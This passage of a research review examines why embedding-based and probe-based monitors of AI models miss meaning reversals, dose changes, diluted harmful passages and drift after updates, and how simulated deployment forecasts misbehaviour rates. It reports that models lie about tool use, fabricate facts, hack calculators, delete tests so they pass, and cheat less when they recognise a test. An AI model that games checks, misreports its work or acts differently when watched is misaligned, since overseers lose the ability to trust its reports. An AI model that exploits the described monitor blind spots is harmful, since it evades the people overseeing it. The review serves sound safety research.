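Embeddings mix the property a researcher wants to measure with everything else about a text, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show with a simple formula. Suppose an embedding had one part, c, for the property of interest, such as whether an answer recommends a treatment, and another part, z, for the topic and style. The cosine similarity of two texts would be

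cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²)).

Suppose an answer's embedding has one part, c, that is +1 if the answer recommends a treatment and −1 if it advises against it, and another part, z, that encodes everything else, including the topic. If z is much longer than c, it largely determines the cosine similarity between two answers. For example, two answers that give opposite advice but share a z of length 5 have a similarity of (−1 + 25)/(1 + 25) = 0.92. Two answers that both recommend a treatment, but on unrelated topics whose z parts have length 5 and are at right angles, have a similarity of only 1/26 = 0.04. Real encoders don't keep the two parts separate, so a researcher can't just drop z.

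*TATA* (2023) uses a general encoder to find passages about the same topic, with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.70, but trains separate embeddings to detect which side a passage takes. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) projected five language models' answers to ten tasks into two dimensions and found that the answers clustered by task.

Training an encoder for the property of interest helps, but the gain may not carry over to new topics. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) describes an encoder trained to judge whether two arguments make the same claim for the same reasons. Its correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower on a topic left out of training. Another remedy, suggested in a position paper by Li, Yu and colleagues, is to rewrite each text to remove the property but keep the topic, then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's.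 This works only if the rewriting changes nothing else.

### Reversals, numbers and small edits

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed "drift guard" that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. It raises an alarm when the cosine similarity of the two falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. The lowest similarity was 0.832. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and its similarity to the original was 0.9608.

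A stricter threshold would not have fixed the guard. The table shows how well its similarity score distinguished each kind of altered instruction from a faithful rewrite, on two sets of texts. An AUC of 0 means every altered instruction scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did.

| Change to the instruction | AUC, first set | AUC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
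| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An encoder that responds mainly to wording will place a reversed instruction closer to the original than a faithful restatement, because the reversal shares more words with the original. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they restate it faithfully by replacing most of the words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared 72% of its distinct words with the original and a full restatement shared 6%.

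Frias then separated the influences of meaning and wording by writing four variants of each original, with the same or opposite meaning in similar or different words. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap, the two best encoders distinguished them with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, while the encoder in the deployed guard performed near chance. So some current encoders register a reversal, but differences in wording easily outweigh it. The ranking of encoders is uncertain because each group contained only ten pairs, labelled by one annotator.

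Other tests also find that embeddings respond weakly to negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave a higher similarity, 0.98. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that negating a sound in a description moved the embedding only 30% as far as replacing it with another sound. The text encoders it tested were trained to match text with audio, so the figure may differ for general text encoders.

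*ALEE* (2026) tests encoders on pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect. Encoders detected explicit negation most easily on all three of its datasets. They did worse when the test swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or a more general term. No encoder was perfect.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the weakness to how encoders infer a word's meaning from the words around it, since opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" occur in similar contexts. The paper fine-tunes encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. This training targets negation and hedging, so a monitor would still need separate tests for other changes, such as altered quantities.

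Quantities are a clear test because their true distances are known. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". Given one phrase and two others to compare it with, an encoder should rate the physically closer one as more similar. The encoders were right 68% of the time on average and the best 75%, while guessing gives 50%. EmbeddingGemma, the encoder used as an example at the start of this report, came last with 63%. Newer and larger encoders were not clearly better. In the two encoders that the paper examines most closely, 2.5 of a unit was closer to 7.5 than to 3, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5".

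In a two-word phrase, an encoder has little to represent except the number, so a number in a full paragraph may have even less influence on the embedding. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on synthetic financial text, where the difference between 2% and 20% growth matters a great deal, and found that the encoders generally struggled to capture such details. If an assistant began recommending ten times the right dose, the embeddings of its outputs could therefore shift very little.

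The same problem is worse in code, where changing one character can open a security hole in a program that is otherwise identical to a safe one. The monitors that Feng and colleagues tested caught almost no insecure code.

A distance between samples can detect a shift that changes each embedding only slightly, because many small differences can add up. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.96 lie 0.28 apart. If an assistant reversed all of its answers and every embedding moved that far in the same direction, the centroid would also move by 0.28, which even a modest sample would reveal. If it reversed only 5% of them, the centroid would move by 0.014 and the squared distance would rise by about 0.0002. With 1,000 outputs per side and an average similarity of 0.5 within each sample, chance alone contributes about 0.001 to the squared distance, and a small change of topic could easily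 contribute more.

### Short passages in long texts

Encoders accept only a limited amount of text, and many discard the rest without warning. Baidya lists this limit as one way encoders differ. If two 2,000-token replies begin with the same 512 tokens, an encoder that truncates at 512 tokens gives them identical embeddings, even if the rest differs.

A longer limit leaves the problem of averaging. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 tokens are harmful, and the harmful and harmless tokens have average vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. The whole reply then averages to 0.975 of the harmless vector plus 0.025 of the harmful one. Its cosine similarity to an entirely harmless reply is

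0.975 / √(0.975² + 0.025²) = 0.9997.

This calculation treats the tokens as independent, but in a real encoder a harmful passage also affects the vectors of surrounding tokens, so the change could be larger. An encoder that keeps only the last token's vector avoids averaging, but it can miss the passage if that vector retains little of the earlier text. The grant example shows that dilution can begin within a single sentence.

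A monitor can instead split each reply into passages, embed them separately and use the most suspicious score, but each added passage is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of safe 50-token passages, and its errors are independent, it will flag 33% of safe replies that contain 40 passages. The researcher therefore has to set the threshold on whole replies of realistic length. Splitting also separates a sentence from its context, which can affect whether the sentence is harmful.

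### Uneven directions and arbitrary scales

Embeddings often occupy a narrow part of the available space, which researchers call anisotropy. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) share a large first coordinate, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. A similarity of 0.98 therefore means little unless the researcher knows how similar two unrelated texts usually are.

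How often a word is used also affects cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compares pairs of uses in which a word has the same meaning. Each doubling of the word's frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01, so such pairs would score roughly 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common.

How much anisotropy matters depends on the measure. A component shared by all the embeddings cancels when a researcher subtracts one centroid from another or computes the distances for a Gaussian kernel, but it still affects whether a pair passes a fixed cosine threshold. In Kadadekar's tests, the encoders whose average safe and unsafe embeddings were most nearly parallel still separated the two groups best once a classifier used the small differences.

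If an encoder records a property but cosine similarity gives it too little weight, reweighting the dimensions should help. Opitz and Michail tested this by training a regression to predict physical distance from the differences in each dimension. On held-out phrases, the average rank correlation with true distance rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, and no encoder exceeded 0.52. For EmbeddingGemma, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.21. The uneven geometry is therefore not the main reason encoders handle quantities badly, although a more flexible model might recover more.

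Some embeddings do register negation, although ordinary similarity largely ignores it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders that had learned to match captions with images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. The movements for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, a fairly consistent direction that a classifier could learn to use.

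Researchers also dispute whether cosine similarity has a definite meaning. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model might predict a user's interest in a film by multiplying matching entries of the user's and film's embeddings, then adding the products. Suppose two films have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Multiplying every film's first coordinate by 10 and dividing every user's first coordinate by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.98. Using 0.1 instead of 10 gives −0.98. Some training methods don't determine this scale, and others set it through a penalty chosen for unrelated reasons.

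*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument to neural networks, where stretching a representation can leave its information unchanged. It recommends quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as Mahalanobis distance, because its covariance matrix stretches along with the embeddings. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is real but arises only when the training objective and the similarity measure don't match. An encoder that had to produce vectors of length 1 during training cannot stretch one coordinate freely.

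The reply is convincing for encoders trained to compare texts by cosine. It doesn't cover the hidden states of a general language model, which aren't trained for that. Dividing those states by their length afterwards leaves the relative scale of their coordinates just as arbitrary. Even a well-defined cosine can measure the wrong thing, as the drift guard shows.

### Actions that leave no trace in the reply

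An assistant that can run programs has effects beyond its text. Suppose a user asks it to repair a program that fails a test. In one run it corrects the faulty function, and in another it deletes the test. It replies both times, "I fixed the problem and all tests now pass." The two replies have the same embedding, so the distance between them is zero whichever encoder or kernel the researcher uses.

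Embeddings of a model's replies also fail to register calculator hacking, in which the model misuses its browser tool, or an assistant that answers a question properly while sending the user's data elsewhere. A monitor needs a record of which tools the model called and with what inputs, what the tools returned, and which files changed, so that it can compare the reply with the record.

Embedding the record of a model's actions as text would help only partly. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ from one that deletes a user's documents by a single word in a long log, and that word may barely change the embedding. Harmless changes, such as new file names or a different order of steps, could produce large embedding distances. Direct checks are more reliable for properties that a program can count, such as deleted files, changed permissions or messages to unknown addresses.

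### When the monitored model is updated

A classifier that reads the monitored model's hidden states can fail after an update even if the model's outputs are unchanged. The most alarming evidence comes from Sahoo and colleagues, whose toxic-comment classifier did no better than guessing under simulated drift. They tested three kinds of drift, increasing the size σ in steps up to 0.15. The angles below, calculated from their formulas, show how far the drift turns a typical embedding of length 1.

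| Simulated drift | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise in each of 896 dimensions | 31° | 77° |
| The same vector of length σ added to every embedding | 1° | 9° |
| Partial rotation of the whole space | 2° | 14° |

AUC fell by less than 5% as long as σ stayed below 0.01, then collapsed abruptly. About 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8, and predictions made with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. Random noise pushes scores in both directions without shrinking them, so the classifier remains confident while its answers become arbitrary. Average confidence fell by just 14%, so a monitor that tracked only this average could miss the failure.

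The Gaussian result is unsurprising for a turn of 31°, but the other two are harder to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same constant to every score of a linear classifier, so it can't change the order of the scores. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards would change that order only slightly. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.5 for all three kinds of drift at the largest size. They also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic text harder to separate, but they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruction-trained one, so size could explain the difference.

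Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, changed two models instead of simulating the changes, and tested classifiers for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals. Storing the weights at lower precision did little damage. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the method, and no classifier fell below 0.70. After fine-tuning, AUC fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests and ended below 0.70 in 13.75%. Classifiers for personal data were the most fragile, and those for refusals the least.

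Duan's classifiers read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 cases, classifiers that read the response lost 0.08 AUC on average, versus 0.03 for those that read the prompt, so output monitors may be more fragile than the main results suggest. New classifiers trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still present but encoded differently.

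*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a different failure in 16 public model updates. Shire and Kim trained classifiers to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept the classifiers and thresholds unchanged after the update. Across 18 tests, AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them, once rising from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and recall fell from 74% to 37%.

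These results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An update that raises every score equally leaves the AUC unchanged but pushes many safe texts over a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim may also have found much smaller changes in AUC because they used the layer where each classifier worked best on the old model, while Duan included six fixed layers.

So real updates do cause failures, but neither study found the general drop to chance performance that Sahoo and colleagues simulated. The fix can also be simpler than retraining. Shire and Kim stored a set of harmless prompts, scored them with the updated model and reset the threshold. In the nine tests in the first part of their study, this brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

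### Comparing two encoder versions

Replacing a separate encoder causes a more basic problem. Training an encoder determines which texts should be close together, but usually not what each direction stands for. Suppose the old version places two texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new version places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosine between the two texts is 0 in both versions, so their measured similarity hasn't changed. But the cosine between each text's old and new embeddings is also 0. A monitor that compared reference embeddings from the old version with deployment embeddings from the new one would report a large shift even if the texts were identical.

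The reliable fix is to keep the reference texts and embed both samples again with the same encoder, which removes the mismatch completely and takes little compute for a few thousand texts. Old thresholds and classifiers still need to be recalibrated or retrained, because the new encoder may space the texts differently. The same fix works when the monitored model is its own encoder. Embedding the old outputs with the updated model separates a change in the embeddings from a change in what the model writes.

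If the texts no longer exist, for example because of privacy rules, a researcher can try to align the two spaces. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, takes some other texts embedded by both versions and finds the rotation R (possibly with a reflection) that brings the new embeddings closest to the old ones. With the old embeddings as the columns of A and the new ones as the columns of B, it minimises

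‖A − RB‖².

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of ABᵀ. In the example, R turns the new space back by 90 degrees and the match is exact.

Real encoders differ by more than a rotation. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports that alignment recovered 95% to 99% of the search results that the new encoder finds on its own. Its unaligned baseline is hard to interpret because the two text encoders produce vectors of 384 and 768 numbers, and the paper does not explain how it compared them directly. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more pairs of encoders and measured whether searches found documents that people had marked as relevant. Rotation kept between 6% and 98% of the new encoder's success, with a median of 60%. Of 15 pairs tested with several alignment methods, only one pair, from the same family, did better after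 alignment than the old encoder alone, and the margin was negligible.

Search also tolerates more error than measuring a shift does, because it only has to place the right documents near the top. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, the typical alignment error was 56% of the length of the old embeddings, even for the best-aligned pair of different encoders. Reversing the drug instruction moved its embedding by only 28% of an embedding's length, though in another encoder. Averaging over many texts would cancel some of the alignment error, but any part that depends on topic or style would remain and could look like a shift.

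Aligning hidden states has worked better. Duan fitted a map from the updated states to the old ones and repaired all 111 classifiers that needed it, but counted a classifier as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that a similar map preserved AUC, but the false positive rate at the old threshold was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test. The threshold therefore needs to be reset after alignment too.

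*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each text by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor texts instead of by its original coordinates. Each model version embeds the anchors itself. If the two versions' embeddings differ only by a rotation, these similarities are the same in both. Other differences still change them, and a poor choice of anchors could hide the property that matters.

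### Testing the instrument

A researcher can measure an encoder's sensitivity by making changes of known size to real outputs. They might reverse the advice in 1%, 5% and 20% of 1,000 outputs and record how often the full procedure detects the change at each level. Separate tests should alter doses, remove warnings and insert a harmful passage near the end of a long reply. If the procedure misses a 20% reversal, a small embedding distance between training and deployment outputs is no evidence that the advice is unchanged.

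These results should be compared with the effect of harmless edits. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negations with inserted noise words, and *The Sound of Absence* uses replacing one sound with another as its baseline. For an assistant, the researcher could paraphrase each reply without changing its advice. A measure that responds more to the paraphrases than to the reversals is mostly measuring style. The planted texts should also come from more than one author. Frias tried to repair the drift guard by combining cosine similarity with word overlap, but the new version was 75% accurate on the texts used to fit it and only 53% accurate on texts written separately.

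A researcher can measure how much distance the procedure produces on its own by making comparisons in which nothing changed, such as comparing parts of the reference sample with each other or embedding the same texts on different machines. Shire and Kim ran one model on two kinds of graphics processor and got exactly the same hidden states at only one of 17 layers. A classifier's false positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value, so the numerical differences were harmless for that classifier even though so few layers matched exactly.

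Using several encoders can show whether a conclusion depends on one of them. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the writing of 412 people changed from year to year and compared this with the change in text that language models wrote on the same topics. With sentence embeddings, the human text drifted more in 75% to 85% of the comparisons, depending on the model. With vectors based on word counts, it drifted more in only 20% to 33%. Both results can be correct, since the first measure responds more to subject matter and the second to vocabulary, but the choice of measure could change which text appears more stable.

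Consistent results across encoders are stronger evidence when the encoders differ in design and training. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters got consistent rankings of language models from three encoders, but all three belonged to the Sentence-BERT family and could miss the same things. Franca and Tong used more varied encoders and got conflicting rankings of text generators.

Simple baselines show whether the encoder adds anything. Reply length nearly matched or beat the safe-centroid score in Kadadekar's audit, and word overlap is an equally simple baseline for any measure that compares an output with an earlier version. All nine encoder configurations in Frias's experiment distinguished similar from different wording almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.975, but their AUCs for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite one ranged from below chance to 0.815. A researcher who reports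 that an embedding measure detected a change should therefore also report whether a count of shared words detected it just as well.

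## How different are outputs in testing and deployment when behaviour is counted directly?

Researchers can also compare testing with deployment without embeddings. They choose a behaviour, such as inventing a search result, and have people or a judge model count how often it appears in outputs from each setting. If the rate rises from 65 per 100,000 replies before release to 207 afterwards, a behaviour the developer would want to stop has become about three times as common. An embedding distance can't show this by itself, so these rates are also a natural standard for judging embedding measures.

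The comparison is only as reliable as the test it uses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made their forecasts with a method called deployment simulation. It starts with the replay described earlier, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in randomly chosen real conversations, and then has three more steps.

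1. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
2. Write a fixed grading instruction for each named behaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
3. After release, apply the same instructions to real replies and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series reasoning models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The researchers excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

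The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which treats an error by a factor of two the same way for rare and common behaviours. This figure overstates how good the forecasts are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and outcome, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88. Using the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives about 0.87.

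The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among disallowed-content rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). However, three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply in that test, so it predicted no change. Excluding extremism narrows the gap to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

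Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. A forecast scores worse the less probable it made the observed count. The table shows rates for five of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
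|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. Overall, it was less accurate than repeating the old rates, though this result depends heavily on those two behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would make the simulation the more accurate of the two, while excluding lying about tools would more than double the gap. The largest proportional error was on calculator hacking, where the simulation was off by a factor of 21 and repeating the old rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

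For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This selection favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11 behaviours. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The simulation beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat that result as confirmatory because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

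### Separating changed prompts from an unfaithful copy

A forecast can fail because users start different conversations or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own deployment. Write r(A → B) for the rate when model A answers conversations from model B's deployment in the simulator, and r(A) for A's rate in real use. Then

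r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left-hand side is the forecast's error. Only the conversations differ in the first bracket, so it measures the effect of changed prompts. Only the environment differs in the second.

Suppose the forecast is 5 cases per 100,000, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and real use gives 40. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 8, with a factor of 2 coming from changed prompts and a factor of 4 from the environment. If real use had given 5, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have looked perfect.

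The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed the software. This counts as a behaviour shift here because the same model, given the same conversation, behaved differently in the simulation.

Rates also varied while a single model was in service. The typical weekly variation was larger than the typical difference between successive models, although the largest changes occurred between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to the system prompt. A developer who compares one week before a release with one week after could easily blame the new model for a change that would have happened anyway.

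### Simulating tools

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is harder to replay. Rebuilding everything it could interact with is often impractical, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

The test covered about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. In each trial, a judge model was given the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. This resembles a classifier two-sample test, except that the judge follows written instructions instead of learning from labelled examples. The judge would pick a perfect simulation half of the time.

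A basic simulator won only 11.6% of trials. It won 49.5% after the team gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

That result shows that this judge could not tell the continuations apart, but it does not show that they were alike. The real sessions came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, and a trained classifier might well have distinguished them, since such classifiers can usually identify a chat model from the words it tends to use. The judge may still have been good at noticing implausible tool responses, which was its purpose.

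### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried WildChat, a public set of chats from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the study compared the graded rates with those from real use.

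The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, also did it in the WildChat test at about the rate seen in use. In the related test by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat result is fairly good for such old, short conversations. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

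WildChat contains little agentic work, and the forecasts were worst for the six behaviours most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The larger figure may come from a different calculation in which a few rates near zero produce very large ratios.

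Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to identify what the model was unsure about.

### How often models recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also removes many of the cues that distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the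 real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not, while working, think about whether it is being tested, so the team also had a monitor read the model's chain of thought. In tests for scheming, 26.8% of transcripts explicitly mentioned being in an evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real use. Nearly all of those test transcripts came from one large test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%. Several other scheming tests produced no such remarks, so the pooled rate is a poor estimate for a typical test.

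The monitor also checked for metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how it is graded or overseen. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can metagame without believing it is being tested, and it can be wrong about who is watching. Metagaming appeared in 62% of the scheming transcripts and 76% of those from tests for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), but in only 0.12% of real conversations. Rates were also high on some ordinary tests of ability, including 29% on SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs.

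None of these figures shows how much the awareness changed the test results. In Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge that could draw on the model's internal states found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the report gives almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. If awareness raised or lowered the misconduct rate by ten percentage points in the affected transcripts, the audit's overall rate would be 4.3 points too high or too low, respectively.

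### Models can behave worse in tests

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

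The real situations were comparable to the tests but not copies of them, so a prompt shift could account for part of the gap if the tests contained harder cases. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment within the tests, changing only what the agent was told about them. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

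*AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that it checked resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. A plausible explanation is that a model looking for planted instructions dismisses a genuine warning as one of them.

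The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models whose reasoning most often got the test's purpose wrong. Together with the experiment, this makes misreading the test a good candidate for the cause. It doesn't show how much of the gap misreading explains, because there were only six models and the ones that misread tests may differ in other ways.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 changed in the more familiar direction, cheating less when told it was being tested. The task was a honeypot, built to offer an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53%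 with it.

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used a single environment and only the added line that had seemed most telling in earlier work. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation changes little, because the added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour, which also strongly hinted at its purpose.

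A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that tests always make models look safer, or always less safe. A correction measured on one model also may not suit the next. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reported in December 2026 that each new generation of its models recognises tests more often. Scores on an unchanged test could then rise or fall because newer models are more likely to recognise it as a test.

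Using a test to guide training creates another gap. The blogger nostalgebraist describes a process in which a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model, adjusts the training until most of them pass, and releases the result. Because the training was adjusted to produce passes, the released model's pass is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Such tests can still be useful. OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on tests it built from failures in real use also led to safer behaviour after release.

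### What counting misses

A grader finds only the behaviours its instructions describe. Calculator hacking had no name until GPT-5.1 introduced it, so a fixed list written earlier would have left it out. Deployment simulation therefore includes an automated search for unnamed misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that this search would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The search found nothing new in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, so the team concluded that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

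Users' reactions offer another way to find unnamed failures. Sheahan had reasoning models examine users' responses to an assistant to detect and diagnose failures. This method depends on users noticing the problem, which they may not do if the assistant has deceived them.

Grader error is harder to see, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a behaviour truly occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, and the grader also flags 100 harmless ones. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 110 per 100,000, so the forecast will look accurate. If the true rate then triples to 30, the measured rate rises only to about 130. The correlation of 0.91 therefore shows that flagged rates in simulation correlate strongly with those in use, but not how many of the flags are right.

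Several of the definitions also depend on the chain of thought. For instance, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. A model that stopped writing such thoughts would have a lower measured rate of fabrication even if it told users the same falsehoods. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

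Reading flagged outputs helps, but readers make mistakes too. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice first thought the flags were bugs, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. Outside reviewers may find problems that a developer's own staff overlook. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

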